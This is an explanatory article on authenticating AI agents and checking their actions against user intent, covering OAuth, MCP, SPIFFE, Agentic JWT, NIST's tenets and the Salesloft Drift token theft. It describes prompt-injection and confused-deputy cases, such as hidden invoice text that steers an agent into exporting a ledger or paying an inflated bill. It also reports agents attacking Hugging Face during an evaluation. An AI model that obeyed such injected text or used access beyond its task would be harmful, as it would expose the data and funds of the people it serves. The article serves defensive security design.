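# Secretless authentication and intent-aware authorisation for AI agents

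## Why a valid credential does not settle what an AI agent may do

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and calls ordinary software tools, such as a database, an email service or a payment system, until a task ends. Most of these tools have access controls, so the agent needs a credential, and developers often give it a long-lived key that grants far more access than the task requires. Secretless authentication and intent-aware authorisation are two responses to this practice. With secretless authentication, an agent proves its identity using short-lived credentials that it receives at run time, so nobody has to store a password or key in advance. With intent-aware authorisation, a service, or a checkpoint in front of it, checks each action against both the person's request and the agent's general permissions. Much of the work on both dates from 2025 and 2026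 and consists of standards drafts, preprints and prototypes, though it builds on identity standards that companies already use.

Suppose Dana, who handles a company's supplier payments, asks an agent to summarise last month's invoices and draft a payment of 1,240 euros for invoice 4471. The agent's standing permissions in the company's invoice system allow both tasks, but they also allow bulk export and payment of any invoice. If the agent exports the entire ledger, that call carries the same valid credential as the draft payment Dana asked for.

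Security engineers distinguish two checks that the invoice system could make. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation decides whether that party may do the particular thing it asks for. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) frames the question for any service as whether this agent may perform this action for this party at this time. Authentication answers only the part of that question about identity.

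### Keys, tokens and signatures

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer and requires with every request. The service uses the key to find the customer's account, and it accepts the key from anyone who has copied it. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo note that keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. They also describe people sharing their own login details with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted.

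A bearer token works for whoever holds it. Unlike most API keys, it usually has an expiry time and some stated limit on its use, but until it expires, a thief can use it as freely as its owner. Proof of possession defends against this. The client (the software making the request) generates a pair of mathematically linked keys and keeps the private one, and the issuer ties the token to the public one. With each request, the client signs a short, fresh statement using the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. A thief with only the token cannot produce the signature. NIST recommends one such scheme, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), as a remedy for many kinds of token theft. DPoP does not stop a wrong call from the legitimate agent, which has the private key and signs correctly.

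Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are small sets of statements, called claims, signed by an issuer. A token for Dana's agent might name the company's login server as issuer, Dana as subject, the agent application as client and the invoice system as audience, and expire in ten minutes. The invoice system verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, which confirms that the issuer made these claims and that nobody has altered them since. But the issuer usually signs the claims before the agent has chosen its next action, so their truth doesn't show whether that action is sensible.

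### OAuth, tool calls and policy engines

OAuth is the standard framework for giving an application limited access to a service without sharing a password. It has four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here Dana (or, strictly, her employer). The client is the application that wants access, here the agent. The authorisation server checks the request, asks for consent where required, and issues an access token. The resource server is the service that accepts the token, here the invoice system. Short labels called scopes, such as `invoices:read` or `payments:write`, specify the token's permissions.

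Agents increasingly reach their tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that gives all tools a common calling format. When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the July 2026 version, it put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. The format itself is simple. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, a client sends `tools/list` to learn which tools a server offers, and the server returns a name and a schema of accepted arguments for each, usually with a description. To run one, the client sends `tools/call`. Without its routine metadata, the call Dana wants might look like this:

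```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "draft_payment",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "4471", "amount_eur": 1240 }
  }
}
```

A bulk export has the same structure, with `export_invoices` as the name and different arguments. The required metadata consists of the protocol version and the client's name, version and capabilities. It doesn't include Dana's request, so the server doesn't receive the sentence that prompted the action unless a developer adds it.

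Authorisation is optional in MCP. A server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment, commonly as a stored key. For servers on the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) maps the parties on to OAuth's roles, and a first connection runs roughly as follows. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and directs the client to the authorisation server, and the refusal may also name the scopes the client needs. The client opens the authorisation server's page in Dana's browser and specifies which MCP server it is trying to reach. Dana logs in and approves. Her browser returns a one-time code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token and attaches that as a bearer token to every later request. The MCP server must check that the authorisation server issued the token for this MCP server and for no other service.

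Permissions can accumulate under this arrangement. When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before. It keeps the old scopes because other operations may depend on them, but this means that a scope Dana approved for an audit export in March may still be in the token when she wants a summary in June.

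Because scopes are coarse, many organisations add a policy engine, a component that evaluates written rules outside the application's own code. The policy decision point applies the rules and returns a verdict, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of the request, blocks it or lets it through. For example, a rule might allow an agent acting for the accounts team to pay any approved invoice under 10,000 euros. This rule would allow the agent to pay invoice 4471, but also every other approved invoice below the limit. It is a static policy, which fixes what the agent may do regardless of the current request. The engine can use only the facts it is given, and under a static policy those do not include Dana's instruction.

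### When a language model picks the action

Conventional applications have also used coarse scopes and static rules for years. This works tolerably well because a developer decides in advance which call each click makes. If Dana presses a "draft payment" button beside invoice 4471, the application makes one call with one set of arguments. South describes such clicks and form submissions as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent has to work from less explicit input, such as South's example of a user who uploads a scanned invoice along with a voice command.

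In an agent, the application sends the language model Dana's request, the list of tools and the results of earlier calls. The model's output names the next tool and its arguments, and the application runs that tool. The link between request and call is therefore made at run time, and the same request may lead to a different call on another day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes from this that a model's output should be an input to the authorisation decision and never the decision itself. NIST's later design tenets, from October 2026, similarly separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

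An agent can cause harm without any attacker. The model's output might call the payment tool when Dana asked for a draft, or transpose two digits and name invoice 4417. It might export the whole ledger as a quick way to get one month of it. The agent's standing permissions allow all of these actions. NIST gives a more serious example of what an agent with broad access may do unintentionally, which is to delete entire datasets.

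An outsider can also cause such a call deliberately through prompt injection. This means placing instructions in text that a language model will process, so that its output follows them instead of, or in addition to, the user's request. For example, a supplier might add a line of tiny white type to an invoice with instructions to export all invoices and send them to an outside address. Dana asks for a summary, so the agent opens the invoice, and its next tool call is the export.

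The attack is possible because the model receives Dana's instruction and the supplier's text in the same input, with no dependable barrier between them. Surapani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which injected text changed whether applications called an API or disclosed data. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on the world. As that share grows, injected text can affect more of the actions agents take, as well as the summaries they write.

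A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they aren't authorised to do themselves. For example, a supplier that cannot log in to a company's invoice system can still write on its invoice that a second, inflated bill is overdue and needs paying at once. The company's AI agent, which is authorised to pay any invoice, then pays the inflated bill.

This problem is much older than language models. The Decentralized Identity Foundation connects it with access-control lists, the scheme in which the owner of a file lists who may read it and who may write to it. A system that consults such a list finds out whether the caller may write to the file. It does not find out who put the caller up to it. (In Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* the same name covers a narrower attack, in which a malicious client exploits a proxy server's client registration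 and consent cookies to obtain an authorisation code without the user's proper consent.)

Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem overlap but are not the same. Text that merely makes a summary more favourable to one supplier is an injection, but it doesn't use anyone's authority. An ordinary batch program can be a confused deputy without a language model. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, since the agent ends up acting on untrusted content with the user's authority. That fits the invoice case well. The summary in Biometric Update, where untrusted input misleads an agent into expanding its own access, fits it less well, because Dana's agent already had all the access the supplier needed.

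### Which software, for whom, and whether the request justifies the action

When the export call arrives, the invoice system could check which software is calling, on whose behalf, and whether Dana's request justifies this action. These are separate checks, and common credentials help with some more than others. The table draws on Surapani and colleagues' comparison of credential types. In its last row, "workload identity" means an identity for a running piece of software, such as the SPIFFE standard provides.

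| Credential | Which software is calling | For whom | Whether the request justifies the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Unknown; any holder can use it | At most the account behind the key | No evidence |
| OAuth bearer token | The client that obtained it, though perhaps not the current holder | The user who approved access | Only whether a scope covers this kind of action |
| Token with proof of possession | A client that controls the matching private key | As for the bearer token | As for the bearer token |
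| Login assertion (OpenID Connect) | Not its purpose | The user who logged in | No evidence |
| Workload identity | The running software | Unknown without further context | No evidence |

Combining rows of the table helps, up to a point. If Dana's agent has a workload identity and a ten-minute token that names her, is valid only for the invoice system and requires proof of possession, a thief will find the token hard to use. But if the injected line in the supplier's invoice causes the agent to request an export, the invoice system will correctly verify that the genuine agent is acting for Dana with a scope that permits exports, and it will release the ledger.

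Removing the export permission would stop this particular export, and it is sound practice wherever the agent never needs the permission. But people want agents for tasks they have not listed in advance, which South counts as a standing conflict between flexible agents and the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task needs. Scopes are also too coarse to resolve this. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `email.send` specifies neither the recipient nor the task. Similarly, `payments:write` does not distinguish invoice 4471 from any other. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a client request something as specific as one payment of 1,240 euros, but a person or program must still translate Dana's sentence into that request.

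The other reply is to ask Dana for approval. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that developers always let a person deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. This depends on Dana reading what she approves. NIST compares the likely result of constant prompting to login attacks in which criminals send approval requests to a phone until the tired owner accepts one. If Dana has clicked "allow" forty times that morning to get her summaries, her click on the export is poor evidence that she wanted it.

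## What an agent's identity refers to

When the invoice system confirms that a call comes from Dana's agent, it could be identifying the software product, one running copy of it, its configuration, the organisation that operates it, or the person it acts for. People use "the agent's identity" for all five, and each meaning supports a different decision. The configuration consists of the language model, the tools and the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of every request.

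| What "identity" refers to | In Dana's case | What it lets the invoice system decide |
|---|---|---|
| Software product | The invoice assistant, version 3 | Whether to admit this product at all, or to block a version with a known flaw |
| Running instance | The copy that started at 9:02 this morning | Which copy to cut off, and which copy made a logged call |
| Configuration | That copy's model, system prompt and tools | Whether this is still the agent that someone reviewed |
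| Operator | Her employer | Whose company-wide rules apply, and whom to hold responsible |
| Person acted for | Dana | Which records the agent may reach, given what Dana may reach herself |

A service can learn most of what it needs to know about ordinary software's configuration from the product and version, because the same program does much the same things every day. But Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's range of actions depends on the tools connected to it at the time, which can change without anyone deploying new code. They also distinguish the agent's operator from its user. An employer operating an agent may forbid something the user asks for, or connect the agent to a payroll tool that the user has no right to use, so a service needs to know who the operator and the user are.

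The credentials compared earlier each cover one or two rows of this table. In their survey, Surapani and colleagues also review decentralised identifiers, which are names that a holder can prove control of without a central registry, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder. Companies could use these to share facts about an agent, its owner and its delegated authority. But Surapani and colleagues consider their use for tool calls immature, partly because nobody has settled who may issue such statements or how partners learn that one has been withdrawn. They conclude that agents need several credentials together, and that nobody has yet solved how to enforce the combination at the speed agents work.

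### One identifier for each agent

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to combine them. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Its six authors work at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. They define no new protocol. They argue that an agent is a workload like any other running software, and that companies already have standards for naming and authenticating workloads. The language model is a separate service that the workload calls, much as it calls the invoice system.

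The July 2026 version of the draft describes an Agent Identity Management System. This is a conceptual model and could be spread over several products. Its components form a stack in which the higher ones depend on the lower ones:

1. **Identifier.** Each agent has exactly one, in a format from the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). It may be a SPIFFE identifier such as `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-assistant`, where `example.com` is the trust domain and the rest names the workload within it.
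2. **Credentials.** These tie the identifier to a cryptographic key, so that a caller has to back up the name it claims.
3. **Provisioning.** A component of the platform checks the agent and its surroundings, then issues short-lived credentials at run time.
4. **Authentication.** The agent uses its credentials to prove its identity to tools and to the language model.
5. **Authorisation.** In an OAuth access token, `client_id` names the agent and `sub` names the user it acts for. The service receiving the token must consider both.
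6. **Monitoring and remediation.** Services log each decision and reduce access when they receive a warning, such as notice that Dana's session has ended.
7. **Policy.** The operator's rules and settings govern all the components above.
8. **Compliance.** Auditors compare the logs with the policy.

A mistake in assigning identifiers to agents also affects the systems that rely on those identifiers, including audit logs. Kasselman and colleagues require every log entry to record the agent's identifier, the user if there is one, the action and the decision, among other facts. If two agents share an identifier, an auditor cannot tell from the identifier which of them exported the ledger.

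This design gives two of the five meanings, the agent and the person, their own fields in the token. The trust domain gives some indication of the operator. Configuration is used only as evidence. The draft lists "configuration state" among the signals that an issuer may examine before deciding whether to grant a credential, which identifier to attach and how long the credential should last. It doesn't require the issuer to examine any particular signal.

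### A checksum as the agent's identity

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025), a preprint with a Python prototype, bases an agent's identity on its configuration. It addresses applications in which several agents run inside one process and share one OAuth client identity, so an agent that should only read may act with permissions meant for one that writes.

Agentic JWT identifies each agent by a checksum, a short string computed from a longer text so that any edit to the text changes the string. When a developer registers an agent, the authorisation server computes the checksum from the agent's prompt template, its configuration settings, and the name, signature and description of each tool. The server stores the checksum with the agent's name and public key, and refuses any registration whose checksum matches one already stored.

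At run time, a library inside the application supplies the checksum of the agent that is about to call a service. The server compares it with the registered value and also checks the application's OAuth credentials, so knowing a checksum is not enough to obtain a token. If both checks pass, the server issues a token containing the checksum and claims about the task and the delegation chain. The token identifies the calling agent's configuration to the service without revealing the wording of the prompt.

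This comparison is only as trustworthy as the library, which runs on the client's side. The library sends its own checksum in a header to show that it is genuine, but anyone with a copy of the genuine library can compute that value, so an altered library could send it too. Goswami offers hardware-backed attestation as an option, and it looks close to necessary for a service that doesn't control the client's machines.

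Goswami's prototype has four agents that find and patch vulnerable packages in a code repository, and only one of them needs write permission. Goswami tested a set of modelled attacks against ordinary tokens and then against Agentic JWT, and reports that Agentic JWT blocked every threat request. So far, the test shows that the mechanism works against attacks its designer chose. Goswami leaves the full results to a later paper.

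### Four hard cases

Suppose Dana's employer adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to favour early-payment discounts. Under the Kasselman draft, the agent keeps its identifier, so the logs from before and after the edit stay under one name. Only an issuer that checks configuration could refuse to renew the credential because of the edit. Under Agentic JWT, the edited agent gets no token until someone registers it again. This prompts a review at the right moment, but even a trivial edit, such as correcting a comma, would prompt one. Goswami expects companies to automate re-registration, and a script that approves every edit would remove most of the review's value.

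Surapani and colleagues suggest a middle course that combines a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions. They list a change of prompt or model among the reasons to revoke access. The agent would keep its name but lose its permissions until someone approved the change. This seems better than either scheme alone, at least for changes that somebody notices.

The checksum also covers mostly the prompt template, which has gaps that the application fills with user messages and tool results. The supplier's invoice with its hidden instructions enters through one of these gaps and leaves the checksum unchanged. Goswami proposes rules for what may fill the gaps, but concedes that legitimate text is difficult to distinguish from an injection and that the method still needs testing across real situations. Goswami also writes in one place that the library computes the checksum at each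 token request, but in another that it retrieves the value computed at start-up. If it only retrieves the start-up value, it would miss later changes to the prompt in memory.

Running several copies of an agent causes a different problem. At the end of the month, Dana's employer might run forty copies of the invoice assistant. Kasselman and colleagues require one identifier per agent, but they do not say whether forty copies count as one agent or forty. If the copies share an identifier, the employer can approve them all at once, but revoking it after one copy misbehaves also stops the other thirty-nine. If each copy has its own identifier, the employer can stop a single copy but needs a way to give all forty the same permissions.

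Agentic JWT handles this case worse because identical copies have identical checksums. Its ban on duplicates is meant to stop an attacker who clones an agent's code, but it would also stop the employer from registering the second copy separately. All forty copies would have to share one registration and, since it holds only one public key per agent, apparently one private key as well.

The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, warns that people can clone agents at scale, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The article also describes an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents were meant to work in isolation, and around 700 of them took part in it. An investigator who had only the product's name could not tell the 700 from the rest.

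Suppose Dana's agent starts a sub-agent to read invoice attachments. If the sub-agent runs as a separate workload, the Kasselman draft gives it its own identifier, and the invoice system can restrict it to reading. If it runs inside the parent's process, evidence about that process may look the same for both agents, and the draft has no rule for this case.

Agentic JWT can distinguish a sub-agent from its parent because each agent in a process has its own checksum and requests its own token. But someone must register the sub-agent in advance. If the parent's language model writes a new sub-agent's prompt on the spot, no registration matches and the server refuses to issue a token. This is safe, but it rules out improvised sub-agents, which some developers will want. Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent's registration record state whether it may create sub-agents. They warn that sub-agents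 can bring hidden prompts, separate memories and their own credentials.

The last case is a silent update to a hosted model. Many agents select a model by name and call it on its provider's machines. If the provider replaces the model behind that name, Dana's agent may begin to choose different tools for the same request. Neither scheme would reliably detect this. In the Kasselman draft, the model sits outside the workload, so the workload looks the same. Agentic JWT's checksum can include the model's name, but the name hasn't changed. Goswami doesn't discuss this case, though the result follows from how a checksum works. The provider would have to help fix this, perhaps by offering names that always refer to one version or by sending a signed statement of the version with each reply.

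Kantara calls the general problem "identity drift", meaning that an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust and authorisation stays the same. Changes to tools are easier to catch than changes to models. Agentic JWT's checksum covers tool descriptions, so a rewritten description would produce a mismatch, as long as the library reads the current text. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval, or narrower permissions, whenever a tool is new or its schema changes.

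### Software and instance at the IETF

The questions about copies and sub-agents came up in a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE working groups at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), who took part, describes the session in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*. Participants examined the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers, and Flanagan observes that the standards community has not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and a particular instance of it. She does not report any decision from the session.

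This imprecision matters for the Kasselman draft, which puts the agent's identity in `client_id`. One company might use that field to identify the invoice assistant as a product, while another might use it to identify a single copy. A service that receives tokens from both could then block a whole product when it meant to block one misbehaving copy.

Flanagan doubts that every service needs every kind of identity. Someone deciding who should pay for a mistaken purchase needs to know which parties were involved, what authority they had and what they did. A website that offers agents a more efficient way to enter information may only need to know that its visitor is an agent. A service can sometimes confirm that an agent is authorised to take an action without identifying who authorised it.

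Identifiers could also let different services link one person's activities. The risk seems greatest for a personal agent. If Dana's personal agent showed the same unique identifier to a clinic, a bank and a recruiter, they could combine their records about her even if none of them had received her name. This is a reason to give a service only the identifiers it needs for its decision, and to avoid long-lived instance identifiers where short-lived ones would do.

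### NIST's project and its ten tenets

NIST is studying the same questions through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems with commercial products. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies how AI agents differ from other software agents and how an enterprise might identify them. It also asked whether an agent's identity should persist or be tied to a specific task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

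Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports from a conference talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo that the centre received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. He said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins this kind of work. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to make a more radical break. By August, NIST's position was that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

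On 27 October 2026, NIST followed this with ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a blog post by Booth and three co-authors. As Biometric Update summarises them, the tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. An agent that borrows Dana's login has no such distinct identity. The tenets also call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes are higher, and a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

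NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets according to risk. Preventing a confused deputy, for example, requires delegation, least privilege, a separation between policy and the agent's own choices, and deterministic access decisions. A unique identifier supports delegation by showing who passed authority to whom, but it cannot replace the other three.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The centre plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with example implementations, and will share what it learns with the standards bodies. Galluzzo said the first goal is a set of baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated authority to them.

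## Authenticating without a stored secret

Before the invoice system can rely on any of these identities, Dana's agent has to prove that it is `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-assistant`. Secretless authentication lets it prove this without the long-lived key that a developer would otherwise copy into a configuration file.

The term "secretless" is a little misleading, because private keys and tokens still exist and attackers can still copy them. But the platform creates them only after the program starts, and they expire within minutes or hours, so a copy found in last month's log file no longer works.

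### The first secret

Many companies have moved their keys out of configuration files and into a vault, a service that keeps secrets encrypted and releases them to approved programs. Before releasing a key, the vault must verify that the program requesting it is the invoice assistant. If the assistant proves its identity with a password, someone has to store that password, so the company still has a secret to protect, though only one instead of many. Engineers call this the first-secret problem, or "secret zero".

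Attestation solves this by getting evidence about the program from the platform that runs it. A cloud provider has a record of which virtual machines it started and for which customer. An operating system tracks which file each process came from and which user account it runs under. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, records which container (a program packaged with the files it needs) it launched and under what name. The issuer checks this evidence before granting a credential, so the assistant itself needs no secret.

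Some long-lived keys remain in the underlying infrastructure. The cloud provider signs its statements about virtual machines with its own key, and a computer may contain a security chip with a key installed at the factory. But the company's developers never handle these keys, so they can't paste them into a file.

### From build pipelines to agents

Build pipelines had this problem before AI agents did. A pipeline is a series of automated jobs that compile, test and release software. A job may last only a few minutes and runs with nobody present to log in, yet it often has permission to change a company's live systems. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) traces how pipelines have authenticated, starting with cloud keys that developers stored as pipeline settings. These keys tended to persist in logs, and teams reused them across projects, so it was hard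 to tell which job had done what.

The next step was OpenID Connect federation. The pipeline's host, such as GitHub, gives each job a signed token with the names of its repository, branch and workflow file. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), checks the token and issues temporary credentials. This removes the stored key. However, Avirneni points out that each repository or workflow needs its own mapping to a cloud role, that restructuring a pipeline can break the mapping, and that every host describes its jobs differently. Avirneni therefore recommends SPIFFE, which lets a company run its own issuer and attest workloads on any platform.

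Like pipeline jobs, agents run unattended, start and stop often, and tend to have broad permissions. Kasselman and colleagues apply the same approach to them and call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. But a pipeline job follows steps in a file that someone can review beforehand. Once AWS has verified that a job is running `deploy.yml` from the main branch, the job's actions are fairly predictable. The invoice assistant's identity is much less useful for predicting its next call.

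### How the invoice assistant gets its identity

SPIFFE is a set of specifications, and SPIRE is one implementation of them, which SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes as production-ready. Unlike most of the proposals for agents, it is established software. It has a central server, which signs identities for a trust domain, and a helper program on each machine. The helper is called the SPIRE agent, although it has nothing to do with language models. For the invoice assistant, the process works as follows:

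1. **Registration.** An administrator creates an entry on the SPIRE server. According to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, this entry contains a SPIFFE identifier, a set of selectors and a parent ID. The selectors are facts that must be true of the workload, such as running in the Kubernetes namespace `finance` under the service account `invoice-assistant`. (A service account is a name that Kubernetes gives to software.) The parent ID determines which SPIRE agents may obtain this identity.
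2. **Node attestation.** When a machine starts, its SPIRE agent sends the server evidence about the machine, such as a signed identity document from the cloud provider. If the evidence is good, the server gives the SPIRE agent an identity of its own for later requests.
3. **Workload attestation.** The invoice assistant starts and connects to the Workload API, a local connection point on the same machine. It doesn't log in. The SPIRE agent asks the operating system which process is calling, then asks Kubernetes about that process's container, namespace and service account.
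4. **Matching.** SPIRE compares these facts with the selectors. A payroll program on the same machine would have a different service account, so it wouldn't match the invoice assistant's entry.
5. **Issue.** The SPIRE agent generates a key pair, and the server signs a certificate that ties the public key to the SPIFFE identifier. This is the SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document, or SVID. The assistant receives it with the private key and a trust bundle, the set of public keys it needs to check other workloads' SVIDs.
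6. **Renewal.** SVIDs commonly last one hour, and SPIRE renews them at about half their lifetime, according to Encryption Consulting. The assistant receives each replacement without restarting.

The certificate is an X.509-SVID, the same kind of certificate that secure websites use. SPIRE can also issue a JWT-SVID, a signed token for services that expect a JSON Web Token. Kasselman and colleagues classify JWT-SVIDs as bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, whereas a stolen X.509-SVID is useless without its private key.

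### What the assistant can do with an SVID

The most direct use is mutual TLS. The invoice assistant and the invoice system each present a certificate and prove that they have the matching private key, whereas only the site presents a certificate when a browser opens a secure website. The invoice system then reads the assistant's SPIFFE identifier from the certificate. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) demonstrates this method by connecting an agent service, a document service and a policy service with certificates that last one hour. Red Hat presents the demonstration as work in development and doesn't promise a supported product.

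Mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. If the company puts a gateway in front of the invoice system, the assistant's connection ends at the gateway, which opens another to the invoice system and presents its own certificate. For such cases, Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the assistant attach a signed proof of possession to each request, because the proof passes through the gateway intact. Somebody could copy a request and resend it, so the invoice system also needs to check the intended recipient, the expiry time and a unique identifier.

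An SVID can also replace the client secret in OAuth. An application normally proves its identity to the authorisation server with a password that a developer stored in advance. Under RFC 8705, an OAuth standard that Red Hat builds on, the application presents a certificate over mutual TLS instead. The certificate identifies the invoice assistant but not Dana, so her authority has to come from a separate token.

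The third use is to obtain cloud credentials. Suppose the company keeps scanned invoices in AWS storage. The assistant first asks SPIRE for a JWT-SVID addressed to AWS's Security Token Service, with claims like these:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://spire.example.com",
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-assistant",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790000300
}
```

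AWS fetches the issuer's public keys from the web address in `iss` and verifies the signature. The sample token in Avirneni's paper has a `spiffe://` address in `iss`, which AWS could not use to fetch the keys. AWS then checks that the identifier in `sub` is allowed to use the role the assistant requested, and returns credentials for that role. These credentials last at least 15 minutes.

The two lifetimes add up if someone steals the JWT-SVID. This token lasts 300 seconds, so a thief could exchange it just before it expired and have AWS access until 20 minutes after the token was issued. Avirneni's sample token lasts an hour, which would increase that to 75 minutes.

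In this exchange, AWS grants the role whenever the right workload requests it. Avirneni (2025), in *Decoupling Identity from Access*, argues that such fixed mappings from identity to access become too permissive as an organisation grows, and proposes putting a credential broker between the two. The broker verifies the SVID, checks with a policy engine whether this workload may take this action on this resource, and issues a short-lived credential only if the policy allows it. Avirneni compares SPIFFE to a passport office and the broker to border control.

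The broker can also check circumstances such as whether anyone has recorded an approval for a software release. But Avirneni's sample policy checks only the workload's identifier, the resource and the action. It has no field for the reason behind the request, a subject Avirneni leaves to the final paper in the series. The broker paper describes design patterns and their trade-offs but reports no measurements. One central broker gives a company uniform rules and a single log, but every workload then depends on it. Placing a broker beside each workload limits the damage from a break-in but takes more work to maintain.

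### How much a short lifetime helps

A thief who copies a stored 90-day key on its first day can use it 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. This is the basic argument for short lifetimes, and it is a good one when the thief gets a single copy, for example from a log file or an old backup.

The argument is much weaker against an attacker inside the workload. Code running in the invoice assistant's container can connect to the Workload API just as the assistant does. Its namespace and service account match the expected ones, so the SPIRE agent issues it a valid SVID, and does so again at the next renewal. An attacker who stays for time *T*, with credentials that each last for time *L*, can have access for up to *T* + *L*. For a ten-day stay and 15-minute credentials, this is ten days and 15 minutes. A fresh 90-day key would have given access for up to 90 days, only about nine times as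 long.

Short lifetimes still help after the company removes the attacker. Any credentials the attacker copied expire within 15 minutes, even if nobody knows about the copies. For this reason, Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation.

AI agents also make it easier to get inside the workload, because many of them run code that a language model has just written. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a preprint about agents on Kubernetes, lists the risk that such code reads a token from the container it runs in. The preprint recommends running generated code in a separate, temporary container with no credentials. For a company using SPIRE, that container should have no connection to the Workload API either. (Kasselman and colleagues add that the model itself must never have access to credentials, which is a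 separate precaution.)

### The Drift theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft that businesses put on their websites. It held OAuth tokens that let it connect to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025 someone stole those tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, dates the theft of customer data to between 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

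Salesloft later said the intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens there, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports. Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into the account, according to CyberScoop.

One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline:

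| August 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | The intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential and lists the types of record |
| 13th to 16th | The intruder studies the records and usage limits, and counts the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | The intruder exports the text of the support cases |
| 20th | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
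| 23rd | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The intruder's access lasted about 109 hours, from the first login to the end of the export. A 15-minute token copied on the evening of the 12th would have expired long before the next login, at 19:33 on the 13th. But the export took only three minutes and 22 seconds, well within the token's lifetime. An intruder who knew about the time limit could have skipped most of the preparation and exported at once, though with a higher risk of hitting a usage limit or setting off an alarm.

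The Hacker News reports that the thieves took refresh tokens, which an application keeps so that it can obtain new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would have done little to stop someone who had a refresh token. In a fully secretless design, Drift would have had no refresh tokens to steal. If Salesforce supported it, Drift's software would have proved its identity each time it needed a short-lived token, and the thieves would have had to stay inside Drift's systems to keep getting new ones. The public accounts don't establish how long they could have stayed there.

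Other measures might have worked better. Cloudflare recommends restricting such connections to known network addresses and binding sessions, so that a stolen token fails elsewhere. The intruder used one address for preparation and another, at a different hosting company, for the export. Cloudflare also began replacing the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week. Weekly replacement is an improvement, but the whole attack took less than five days, so a credential stolen just after a change would have stayed valid throughout.

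Short lifetimes would probably have helped most with the thieves' next step, which was to search the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and similar secrets. Larsen and colleagues judge from this search that the main aim was to harvest credentials. A 15-minute token in an old support case would have expired before the thieves found it. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text of its support cases, replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

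None of this would have reduced what Drift was allowed to do. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, which doesn't require permission to export every support case in bulk.

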